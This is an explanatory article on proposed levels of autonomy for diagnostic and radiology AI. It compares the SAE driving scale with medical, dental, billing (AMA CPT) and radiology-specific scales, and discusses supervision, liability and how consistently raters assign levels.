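# Proposed levels of autonomy for diagnostic and radiology AI

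## What is a level of autonomy?

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that divides a task between a person and a machine, from the person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it. The best-known scale describes self-driving cars. Since 2017, doctors, engineers and companies have published similar scales for medical software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these copy the driving scale, often including its numbering from 0 to 5, and set out how much of a diagnosis the software makes and how much is left to a clinician. Many of the examples come from radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images, partly because hospitals already keep their scans as digital files.

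### The six driving levels

The driving scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aircraft industries, issued the standard in January 2014 and revised it in 2018 and 2021. It took most of the levels from an earlier scale by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth, full automation.

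The scale divides up the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for other road users, reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include deciding where to go or when. A driving feature's level depends on the answers to three questions.

Levels of driving automation describe how a person and a system divide the work of driving and watching the road. At level 0 the person does both. A level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. A level 2 feature steers and controls speed together, but the person still has to watch the road. From level 3 upward the system drives and watches the road while it is switched on.

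The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Up to level 3 it is a person. At levels 4 and 5 the system must handle the problem itself, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help.

A driving system's operating domain ("operational design domain" in the standard) is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. Every feature from level 1 to level 4 has such limits. A level 5 system would drive wherever a typically skilled person could, though it might still pull over in a white-out.

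| Level | SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on call | Limited |
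| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car that only beeps at a vehicle in the blind spot, or brakes hard once to avoid a crash, is still at level 0, because warnings and brief interventions do not change the driver's job. This matters for medicine, where much of the software only marks or warns. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the example of level 4 and explains why level 5 is so hard to achieve.

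### From supervising to being on call

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a short summary of the standard, identifies the line between level 2 and level 3 as a key distinction. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the terms, summarizes the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A level 2 car may do all the steering and braking for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to notice whatever the car misses and correct it at once.

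At level 3 the person may stop watching the road and only has to stay "receptive". SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people react to without having monitored it. The system has to detect when it is reaching its limits, prompt the person to take over, and keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. If a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it prompts the person, who takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. With a level 4 feature the person could be asleep, because the car would bring itself to a safe stop.

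So level 3 depends on a person being able to take over a task they have not been following. Carmakers have had trouble selling cars that work this way. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz won German approval for a level 3 system that drove at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. By November 2026, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, Mercedes and BMW were giving up level 3 for now, while driver-assistance systems took on more tasks and robotaxis advanced.

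In radiology, the equivalent step is the change from a doctor checking every scan the software has read to a doctor seeing only the scans the software passes on.

### What the levels are for

SAE International calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", though people often cite them as if they were a safety grade or a law. The standard is voluntary and imposes no requirements, so failing to meet its definition of level 4 is not grounds for calling a feature unsafe or non-compliant. SAE International hopes the terms will help lawmakers decide what their rules cover, and some rules do correspond to a level. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers systems that amount to level 3, though the legal force comes from the regulation, not the SAE standard.

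SAE International's levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5, but it describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so level 4 is not better or more advanced than level 3. For example, driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers, while a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The level number combines the division of work with the difficulty of the conditions, which SAE says in the standard it does for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature therefore needs both its level and its operating domain.

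Few people read the scale that way, and the names "partial", "high" and "full" add to the confusion by suggesting successive steps. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) reports that the car industry is now concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic level 3 performance. J3016 rules out such labels. Adding a plus sign or a decimal point to a level makes it unclear whether the person in the driver's seat must watch the road.

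Two more points in the standard matter for the medical scales based on it. Manufacturers assign the level, and no test can measure it. The level describes what the designers intend the person and the system to do, so someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car still counts as the fallback. Each level applies to a single feature, so one car can have a level 2 motorway assistant and a level 4 parking system.

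Although the word "autonomous" is still used in medicine, J3016 also avoids it, because some people use it only for level 5 and others for any level, and because in law it refers to self-government, which no car has.

### One chest X-ray, step by step

A patient comes to hospital with a fever and a cough, and a doctor orders a chest X-ray. The image then passes through six steps. So far, software can take on work in all but the last.

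The first step is acquisition, in which a radiographer positions the patient and takes the picture. Software already helps with focus and contrast, and it can choose the settings for more complicated scans. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Pant et al., 2022) describes a simulated deployment in which a program assigned the protocols for CT and MRI scans with very few errors.

The image then goes into the hospital's digital archive and joins a queue, where it may wait hours for a radiologist. Triage software (CADt, for computer-aided triage) analyzes the waiting scans and moves any that show a suspected emergency, such as a collapsed lung, to the top. The radiologist still reads the same images, but in a different order.

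Detection means noticing that something is there, in this case a pale patch low in the right lung. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks the spot.

Interpretation means working out whether the patch is pneumonia, fluid, a tumour, an old scar or something else. The radiologist compares it with earlier X-rays and takes the fever into account. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) rates the finding, for instance by giving a probability that it is cancer.

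Then someone has to write the report, which gives the findings and a conclusion to the doctor who ordered the scan. Radiologists usually dictate it. Newer AI systems draft it directly from the images for the radiologist to edit.

Sign-off is the last step, in which a named clinician approves the report and takes responsibility for it. A computer can send out an unsigned report, but then it is unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Pant and colleagues, who work at the Indian company DeepTek Medical Imaging and at a hospital in Pune, leave open whether liability would stay with the doctors or move to the developers and manufacturers.

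### Assistive and autonomous AI

The terms "assistive" and "autonomous" divide this software more roughly than any scale does. A clinician must interpret the output of assistive AI before anything is decided. The output of autonomous AI stands as the result, without a clinician interpreting the same data. The same program can be either. For example, a program that rates an X-ray as normal is assistive if a radiologist then reads the X-ray too, and autonomous if its rating goes out as the report.

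Writers on automation also speak of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a person in the loop, nothing happens until that person has acted on the machine's output, as when a radiologist corrects and signs a draft report. With a person on the loop, the machine acts while the person watches and can step in. A radiologist who follows a running list of scans that the software has closed, and can reopen any of them, is on the loop. The driver at level 2 is also on the loop, since the car does not wait for approval before it brakes. People sometimes use these phrases more loosely. Pant and colleagues use "expert-in-the-loop" for radiologists who give feedback while a company develops its software, which does not mean that anyone looked at a particular patient's scan.

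Whether a clinician can safely supervise the software less depends on how often it misses disease and how often it flags healthy patients. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. For example, suppose the software reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with disease. If it flags 95 of those 100, its sensitivity is 95%. If it clears 540 of the 900 healthy patients, its specificity is 60%.

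As an autonomous tool that closes every scan it clears, this software would remove 545 of the 1,000 X-rays from the radiologists' workload. Five of those 545 patients would be ill but would get a normal report without a doctor looking at the image. As an assistive tool, it would leave all 1,000 X-rays to the radiologists and flag 455 of them, 360 wrongly. The radiologists could still catch the five missed cases if they did not simply trust the software. But people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement would have differed, which is known as automation bias. The figures that matter for assistive AI are therefore those for the radiologist and the software together, which the software's own figures do not reliably predict.

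The developer can also trade one measure for the other. Most such programs give each scan a score and flag those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also raises more false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many patients are ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced about 400 flags, and roughly one in forty would have been correct, compared with one in five before. Sensitivity and specificity can themselves drop when the software moves to a new hospital. Pant and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector, developed on scans from Hong Kong hospitals, that did extremely well on Chinese data but worse on German data.

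That is the medical equivalent of a car leaving its operating domain, and it is harder to notice than a snowstorm. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) redefines the operating domain for clinics, replacing roads and weather with the setting, the type of imaging, the kind of patient, the procedure and its contraindications, and how long a step remains reversible. The kind of patient matters because children, for example, have a mixture of milk and adult teeth and move more during the scan.

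Shujaat also explains why a clinical field would want levels. Without them, it is unclear when a tool only advises and when it decides, when regulators should apply more scrutiny, and how liability shifts as the software does more. Radiology's everyday vocabulary was similarly unclear. "AI-assisted" could describe a mark on an image that a radiologist was free to ignore, or a finished diagnosis that a radiologist glanced at before signing. The driving scale offered finer steps than "assistive" and "autonomous", along with terms for supervision and handover, and many doctors already knew it from cars.

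## What levels have been proposed for clinical AI in general?

By 2019 doctors were applying the levels of driving automation to medicine as a whole. Later scales serve different purposes, such as judging risk, billing insurers and describing dental software, so level 3 on one scale can mean something quite different from level 3 on another.

### Borrowing the numbers from cars

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, compared medical AI with self-driving cars in *High-performance medicine*, a review published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019. Topol kept the car industry's names for the levels of automation and asked how high medicine would get. At level 3, conditional automation, software would interpret images and data while clinicians oversaw it. At level 4, clinicians would act as backup only in very limited conditions, and at level 5 there would be no clinician backup.

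Topol thought medicine would probably never get past level 3 and did not regard the two higher levels as goals. The aim was to combine the strengths of machines and clinicians. Topol allowed an exception for routine matters with minimal risk.

That ceiling applies to medicine as a whole. Topol found it hard to imagine so little human backup across all the conditions that doctors treat, whereas a level 4 car under J3016 only has to drive itself within a limited operating domain. Software that screens for one eye disease in one group of patients can run without a doctor reading the image, and one such product was already on the US market when Topol wrote. So Topol's forecast could hold for medicine in general while individual products go beyond it. The review was not meant as a classification manual, and it had no rules for assigning a product to a level. It also reported no test of whether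 two readers would choose the same level.

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak came closer to a working classification in a 2020 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *When Doctors and AI Interact*, a paper on legal responsibility, quotes their starting point, that the level of autonomy was "broadly accepted to be crucial" to assessing an algorithm's risk but was poorly defined. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from their research group at Harvard, says the scale is meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

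One proposed scale has five levels: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The first two are assistive and the last three are autonomous. A system's level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, who the backup is, and how specific the system is to one clinical domain, health system and population.

Software that marks the pale patch on the chest X-ray is presenting data. If it also gives an 80% probability of pneumonia, it is supporting a decision. In both cases, the radiologist reads the image and decides what to do. With conditional automation, the software's reading replaces the radiologist's, and a clinician remains available as backup. High automation removes the backup, but only for the kinds of patients and hospitals that the system suits. Full automation would remove that restriction too.

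Levels 3 to 5 correspond to those in J3016, the driving scale, and have the same names, but levels 1 and 2 work differently. Level 2 medical software only advises, which would be level 0 in a car.

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak wanted developers to test systems in an assistive role first, and they doubted that level 5 was near. Testing in that order protects patients because a doctor still checks every case. However, the results come from the doctor and the software together, so a developer who wants to remove the doctor also needs to know what the software would have concluded alone.

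*When Doctors and AI Interact* treats the scale as a possible guide to liability, with responsibility moving from the doctor to the system's designers and programmers as automation increases. The paper criticizes this approach, arguing that "autonomy" is very hard to define for algorithms that depend so heavily on the people who shaped their instructions. This is a good objection to the word and a reason to hold developers responsible. It is a weaker objection to the levels themselves, because they describe who does what while the system is running, and even a level 4 car depends on its engineers.

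Other writers have often used the two classes, assistive and autonomous, without the five levels. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on AI in diagnosis, cites Bitterman, Aerts and Mak for the distinction between autonomous tools, which work independently of a human, and assistive tools, which involve a human "to some degree". This wording is looser than the original scale, which classes conditional automation as autonomous even though a clinician remains as backup. Under the looser wording, conditional automation could count as assistive. The 2020 comment did not report testing whether raters would agree on a level.

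A team led by David Lyell at Macquarie University in Sydney studied medical devices that were already authorised and proposed the levels assistive, autonomous information and autonomous decision. A clinician must confirm the output of an assistive device. An autonomous information device supplies a finding or measurement by itself, and the clinician uses it to decide. An autonomous decision device makes the decision. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* reports Lyell's view that Australian health workers are largely unaware of these differences.

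### Levels for billing

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, needed categories for billing. It maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that doctors use to report their services to insurers. A CPT code describes a doctor's work, and its value depends on the time, skill, judgment and stress involved, none of which describes what software does.

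*Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) describes how an AMA working group compared AI products that were on sale or in development with the few existing codes for such services. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 343 software products, many of which had no code. The group drafted a taxonomy, and the panel that controls the codes accepted it in September 2021. It took effect in January 2022 as Appendix S of the code set.

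The taxonomy has three categories. In the original version, assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyses or measures it, and autonomous software interprets it and reaches a conclusion. Frank and colleagues give an example of each:

- Computer-aided detection on mammograms is assistive. It draws attention to something a doctor might miss, and does not reduce the doctor's work.
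- Software that estimates from a CT scan how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow is augmentative. The doctor gets a new number and interprets it.
- Software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is autonomous.

Several of the paper's authors worked for companies with an interest in these codes, including Digital Diagnostics, which makes retinal software of this kind, and the insurer CVS/Aetna.

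In May 2026 the panel approved a revision that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. It mainly changes the line between assistive and augmentative. The new definitions, in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, depend on whether the software produces a "derived parameter", meaning a number or category such as a score, an index or a classification.

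| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a derived parameter or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A derived parameter that differs in kind from the input and contributes to the patient's care | Uses the parameter, usually within another service |
| Autonomous, level I | A recommended diagnosis, treatment or other step | Decides whether to follow the recommendation |
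| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation with an action about to follow | Has a reasonable chance to cancel the action first |
| Autonomous, level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance and can step in |

Software no longer counts as augmentative just because it adds, averages or measures. Developers should show that the new parameter is equivalent to one already in clinical use or, if it has no equivalent, that it affects how doctors manage patients. Assistive software may still use phrases such as "suggestive of" or "likelihood of", so a program that labels a shadow "suggestive of cancer" could be assistive, while one that gives the same shadow a validated cancer score could be augmentative. The radiologist would do almost the same job with either. The AMA classifies software by its output and the part that output plays in care. This is sensible for billing, but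 it makes the categories only a rough guide to how closely a clinician has to supervise.

At autonomous level I, a clinician must act before anything happens to the patient. The software still counts as autonomous because no clinician interprets the data alongside it. For example, software alone might read a diabetic patient's retinal photograph, and a doctor would then decide whether to treat. J3016 doesn't separate interpreting from acting in this way, because a car that monitors the road for its driver also has to drive.

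The revision also changed the autonomous levels. Originally, level II software could initiate a diagnosis or treatment while giving the clinician a chance to override it. In the revised text, the software makes a recommendation, and the clinician must have an opportunity to stop the resulting action before it happens. Frank and colleagues had summarized the original levels in a table, where software interprets at all three levels, recommends at levels II and III, and acts only at level III. In the revised text, recommendations start at level I.

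The panel deliberately chose "autonomous" over "automated". Frank and colleagues point out that a hospital could automatically run a 3D volume measurement on every chest CT scan, even though the measurement has proven use for only some of those patients. A tool can run automatically whether or not a person or machine has made a clinical judgment. The code for retinal software originally used "automated", and the panel changed the word in February 2022.

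Companies use the taxonomy when applying for a code, and the panel uses it when reviewing applications. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43 for the code years 2021 to 2028, covering cardiology, cancer, eye disease and insulin dosing, among other areas. Most new AI services get temporary codes, which let the AMA collect data on use and outcomes before the services qualify for permanent ones.

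A code does not guarantee payment. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the US still has no single standard route for reimbursing AI. In November 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, published a roadmap that would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it. Bettelheim also notes that Medicare could pay rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less labour.

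### When the software starts to act

Shujaat's dental scale (June 2026) covers treatment as well as diagnosis, including software that moves a drill. Its six levels are numbered like those of the driving scale.

| Level | Name | What the software does | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-controlled | Stores or displays information | Everything else | Reading an X-ray without AI |
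| 1 | Assistive | Highlights findings or fills in charts | Supervises throughout and decides | Marking areas on a dental X-ray |
| 2 | Advisory | Recommends a diagnosis or plan | Approves or rejects it | Implant-planning software |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Carries out a set task after the clinician starts it | Watches and can interrupt | Robot guidance along an approved drilling path |
| 4 | High autonomy | Plans and carries out several steps, and refers exceptions to the clinician | Reviews the work at checkpoints | Prototype systems that plan clear aligners and prepare them for manufacture |
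| 5 | Full operational autonomy | Perceives, decides and acts | Little or nothing in real time; the institution reviews the work afterwards | Hypothetical unit for basic dental care in remote areas |

The important change comes at level 3, where the software begins to act on the patient or the workflow. Up to level 2, it only supplies information, and the clinician must approve anything that follows. At level 3, the dentist approves the goal, such as placing an implant at a certain angle and depth, and the machine carries out the movement within fixed limits. It must stop at checkpoints before irreversible steps such as drilling. According to Shujaat, the main danger is a dentist who can interrupt the machine but has stopped paying attention.

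J3016 separates level 2 from level 3 by who watches the road, since a car already acts on the world at level 1. At Shujaat's level 3 the dentist still has to watch, so in that respect the robot is like a level 2 car.

Shujaat's level 5 would be level 4 on the driving scale, because it exists only inside a "highly restricted" operating domain, such as a remote screening unit that offers a few services. The "clinical operating domain", the dental version of the concept, therefore does not widen as the level rises. A system may need a narrower domain because nobody is supervising it in real time. Shujaat also suggests lower levels of autonomy, closer supervision or narrower domains for patients who are frail, have several illnesses or take many medicines.

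As in J3016, each function gets its own level. In Shujaat's example, an implant system outlines the patient's anatomy on a scan and the dentist confirms the outline, which is level 2. Once the dentist has approved the position of the implant, a robot guides the drill and the dentist can override it, which is level 3. A single level for the whole product would hide one of these functions, even though they need different tests. Developers have to show that the outlining is accurate, and that the robot stops when it should and someone can reconstruct afterwards what it did.

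Surgical robots have their own autonomy scales, and *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* puts most FDA-cleared systems at level 1, where the surgeon still controls every movement.

Shujaat assigns the level mainly by how much the software may do independently, and treats risk as partly separate because a higher level does not always mean more risk. If software plans a series of aligners on its own and makes a mistake, an orthodontist may be able to correct it with the next set. A mistake in cutting bone is much harder to undo, even if the software had less autonomy.

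Diagnostic software fits this arrangement less easily. Suppose a program reads a scan as normal and sends out the result without a clinician looking at the image. This goes beyond level 2, where a clinician must approve every output. It doesn't fit level 3 either, because level 3 software carries out a task that a clinician has started and is monitoring, and no one is monitoring here. Anyone applying the scale would first have to decide whether sending the result counts as a clinical action. If it does, the program could be at level 4 or 5, although it has done nothing physical to the patient.

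The levels also come with proposed tests. Developers would check assistive and advisory software on past cases and measure how it affects clinicians' speed, trust and automation bias. Before software acts on its own, it would run alongside clinicians without influencing care. This "shadow mode" records what the software would have done alone, which an assistive trial cannot show. Trials would then count interruptions and measure supervision workload at level 3, and track complications and long-term results at level 4.

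### Scales with more than one dimension

The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a ten-level scale of automation that predates self-driving cars. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a 2024 review, applies it to hospital software. At level 1 the user has full control. At levels 2 to 4 the system presents options or recommends one, and the user makes most of the decisions. At level 5 the system carries out its recommendation if the user approves, and at level 6 the user has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the system acts without telling anyone. The AMA's autonomous level II closely resembles level 6, but has an alert instead of a time limit.

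Sheridan's scale has ten levels, more than any of the clinical scales, but it still reduces a system to one number. In a later model that Shujaat cites, Sheridan and two colleagues separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, because a machine can do much more of one than another. Several recent clinical schemes have also moved away from a single number.

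*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (July 2026), a paper on robots in hospitals, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense and do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and which people approve risky actions and remain accountable. It argues that a single label can hide important differences. For example, a robot that carries supplies down a corridor by itself may have no influence on anyone's treatment, while software that cannot move anything may strongly influence a diagnosis. The paper still sorts systems into low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy, according to who has authority over decisions.

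*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (January 2026) argues that existing classifications, by risk, technical maturity or human involvement, do not settle what a doctor has to disclose to patients or how to obtain their consent. It proposes four levels that combine the software's autonomy in clinical decisions with its effect on the relationship between doctor and patient. The driving scale, J3016, has no equivalent of the second factor, and does not consider whether passengers have been told who is driving.

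*Valuing diagnostic AI* (October 2025) is about payment, like the AMA taxonomy, and it uses the same three terms. It scores the AI's involvement from 1, for software that only points out data, to 5, for software that makes a diagnosis by itself, with augmentative software in the middle. Involvement is one of several dimensions in the model, so a high autonomy score alone would not decide the payment.

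The FDA also outlined a two-axis scheme in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one axis runs from software that informs to software that acts autonomously, and the other shows how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output. The FDA's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not a change in policy.

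### Would two people choose the same level?

A scale is of little use to a hospital or an insurer if two careful people assign the same product different levels. To check for this, researchers usually give several raters the same product descriptions, have each assign levels independently, and compare the answers.

Shujaat states that the dental scale has had no such test and no formal consensus process. The paper includes a checklist to make ratings more consistent. Its items include whether the software can carry out a clinical action, who must approve it and whether a failure is reversible. Shujaat calls it preliminary and lists agreement between raters as future work.

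Raters will probably still disagree sometimes, even with the checklist. Shujaat's examples include software that detects and annotates findings on X-rays at level 1 and AI-assisted detection of tooth decay at level 2. A program that outlines a suspected cavity fits both descriptions. Shujaat acknowledges that examples can span neighbouring levels depending on how a clinic uses them, so raters would need to know how the software is used as well as what it does.

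The AMA taxonomy has been used more than the dental scale, but there is only indirect evidence of how consistently reviewers apply it. Frank and colleagues based their account on the working group's experience and reported no agreement study. Over the next four years, according to the AMA, companies and reviewers said they needed clearer boundaries, especially between assistive and augmentative software, and doctors needed better guidance on when they had to interpret the output themselves. These complaints came from people using the categories for real applications, and they led to the 2026 revision. They show where people had trouble, but the AMA's announcement doesn't report how often reviewers disagreed or whether they tried out the new definitions on the same products before the panel approved them.

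Anyone who runs an agreement study will have to allow for chance. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 products into assistive and augmentative, each calls 70 of them assistive, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

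kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had called 90 products assistive, chance would have produced agreement on 82, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa slightly below zero. The second case may be more realistic for medicine, where most products sit low on these scales. Shujaat's level 4 examples are prototypes and the level 5 example is hypothetical. A study that used only products on sale could report high raw agreement without showing that raters can recognise the upper levels.

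The descriptions that raters receive matter just as much. A description such as "AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays" is not enough to choose a level, because the same program can be assistive in one hospital and autonomous in another. Shujaat's list of what to specify covers the function, the operating domain, who has authority to decide, how people supervise the software, which other systems it can control, what it does when it fails, what records it keeps and how its developer updates it.

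## What levels have been proposed for radiology?

Since 2018, the head of an AI company, Canada's radiologists, an Indian imaging company and a group of Spanish radiologists have each adapted the levels of driving automation to radiology. A scale for radiology alone has fewer tasks to cover than one for all of medicine, so its levels should be easier to tell apart. The same number can mean different things on different scales, though. A radiologist approves every diagnosis at level 2 on the Indian scale, while normal scans can go unread by a radiologist at level 2 on the Spanish one.

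### The trade press

The idea reached many radiologists through vendors. In *Self-driving doctors?*, Rubens (2017) described the SAE levels to readers of the trade site AuntMinnie and suggested devising something similar for medicine. Eran Rubens was chief technology officer for enterprise imaging at Philips Healthcare, which makes scanners and the software that manages their images.

Rubens listed what a scale might contain but did not draw one up. The limits on where a car may drive itself would become limits on the type of exam, the patient's condition or the kind of intervention. Driver supervision would become review and approval by the user, and it would matter whether the AI could explain its reasoning. Unlike J3016, the scale Rubens wanted would also reflect the effect on the patient, since sorting patients by risk is different from prescribing their treatment.

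Rubens also worried that a run of good results might make radiologists trust the software too much. In a fatal crash involving a Tesla Model S, US investigators had found that for most of the trip the car required the driver's hands on the wheel but did not detect them. Radiologists already knew of the opposite problem, in which too many false alarms lead people to ignore the true ones.

A 2018 commentary in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* also used the comparison with cars. According to Radiology Business, its lead author was Kimberly Powell of Nvidia, which was also involved in self-driving cars, and its co-authors were radiologists at Johns Hopkins.

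In Radiology Today in September 2018, Elad Walach, founder and chief executive of Aidoc, which sells AI software for radiology, assigned radiology software to the levels. Walach put most radiologists at level 0. Levels 1 and 2 covered software that prioritises scans, marks findings or helps with diagnosis, while the radiologist still made every decision. At level 3, AI would handle particular conditions, such as tuberculosis on X-rays, without a radiologist's confirmation, but only in certain clinical settings. Walach thought levels 4 and 5 were almost infeasible in the near future because radiologists deal with so many rare and varied cases, and wrote that the long-term vision should stop at level 3.

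Walach described level 4 cars as autonomous in all situations, which under J3016 is true only of level 5. This misreading puts any software restricted to one disease or type of exam at level 3, even if no radiologist is on call. Under J3016, software that read scans for tuberculosis without human backup would be at level 4. Walach's ceiling therefore allowed autonomous AI for simple cases, although it appeared to rule out high automation. This message was reassuring to radiologists, who were the company's customers, but the argument about rare cases is valid regardless of that motive.

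### The Canadian scale

The Canadian Association of Radiologists (CAR) considered levels of autonomy because of a legal question. Its 2019 white paper on the ethical and legal issues of AI covers patient data, algorithms and medical practice. The abstract, available from the Canadian AI institute Amii, lists "levels of autonomy" alongside liability.

An Tang described the association's scale to Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. It runs from 0 to 5, by analogy with self-driving cars. Tang named five of the six levels: no automation, physician assistance, partial automation, high automation and full automation. Tang presumably left out conditional automation, which is level 3 on the driving scale. Tang also told the MPs that the association did not foresee anything that would replace all of a radiologist's work.

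*The legal regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union* (Morales Santos, Lojo Lendoiro and colleagues, 2024) cites the white paper as one of two sources for radiology levels similar to SAE's, so the scale probably appears in the white paper.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a 2020 paper from a British perspective, explains that the CAR treated the degree of autonomy as a critical factor in deciding who is liable for an error. As in the legal reading of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak's scale, liability would shift from the clinician towards the manufacturer as the software does more, but only if the clinician can prove that they used the tool exactly as intended. The hospital that installed it might also bear some responsibility. A scale meant to help assign liability needs a clear boundary at the point where the clinician stops checking each result, and Tang's list lacks that level.

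### Level by level at DeepTek

The fullest proposal is *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*, which Suraj Ghuwalewala, Richa Pant and two colleagues published in December 2022. The four, some of them from DeepTek, declared no conflicts of interest. The article, published as a viewpoint, does not test the scale on real products.

The table divides each level into data handling, interpretation and sign-off. The paper does not specify who signs at levels 3 and 4, so those sign-off entries are inferred from who makes the decision.

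| Level | Data handling | Interpretation | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Radiologist, including film processing | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 1. Radiologist assistance | Software stores, displays and adjusts images | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 2. Partial automation | Software also prioritises scans and extracts image features | Radiologist, with software as an aid | Radiologist approves every diagnosis |
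| 3. Conditional automation | As at level 2 | Software, under predefined conditions | Software's decision stands unless a radiologist overrides it |
| 4. High automation | As at level 2 | Software, except for complex cases it refers | Radiologist only for the referred cases |
| 5. Full automation | Software | Software | Software generates the report |

At level 0, a department still works by hand with film, and Ghuwalewala and colleagues consider radiology well past this stage. At level 1, software adjusts brightness and contrast, helps with focus and stitches partial scans together. The main difficulty at this level is storing the huge amount of data, a problem that digital archives have largely solved. None of this requires AI. A department with a digital archive and no other software would be at level 1 on this scale but at level 0 on Walach's, which counted only help with reading the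 scans.

At level 2, software moves urgent scans up the queue. It may also measure the texture, shape and intensity of a suspicious area, a technique called radiomics, to help predict how a disease will develop. The paper names three reasons for slow progress:

- Good training data are scarce, because experts have to label the scans and rare diseases supply few examples. Developers can add synthetic images, though this method was still new in medical imaging.
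- Privacy laws make it hard to use data outside the hospital, so companies need to work with hospitals.
- The software needs a lot of computing power. Cheaper devices installed on site could do a first screening.

These problems affect almost any medical AI. Solving them would not by itself take a department from level 2 to level 3, because those levels differ in what the radiologist does.

At level 3, the software diagnoses and decides without supervision under predefined conditions, which the paper equates with the conditions used to train the model. If a scan falls outside them, a radiologist must be available to override the result. One obstacle is that the radiologist has to understand the software well enough to know when to trust it. A program that outlines the suspicious area, rather than only labeling the scan "abnormal", gives the radiologist something to check. Another obstacle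 is that radiologists often disagree about the same scan, so the answers used in training may be wrong, though a panel of experts can settle disputed cases. A third is that scanners and imaging protocols differ between hospitals.

The paper does not specify who or what should detect that the conditions no longer hold. In a level 3 car, the system does this. A radiologist who isn't supervising will not know there is anything to override unless the software raises an alert, and software often cannot detect that a scan differs from its training data. "The conditions used to train the model" is also vague. If the training set had X-rays from three makes of scanner and the hospital bought a fourth, the developers would have to decide, and test, whether the new scanner met those conditions.

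At level 4, a person steps in only for complex cases, and only when the software asks. Responding to the system's requests is the person's role at level 3 of the J3016 driving scale. But Ghuwalewala and colleagues also write that these systems must work "independently of conditions", which in a car would be level 5. They say little about systems that need no human backup within a narrow domain, which is what level 4 means in driving.

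The main obstacles at this level are validation and bias. Developers would have to validate the system on data from their own institution and from others. As an example of hidden bias, the paper cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, so Black patients received less than their share of care. Training on images from many countries might help, but privacy law limits sending them abroad. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model on their own computers without sending out the scans, but running the software at many sites is expensive.

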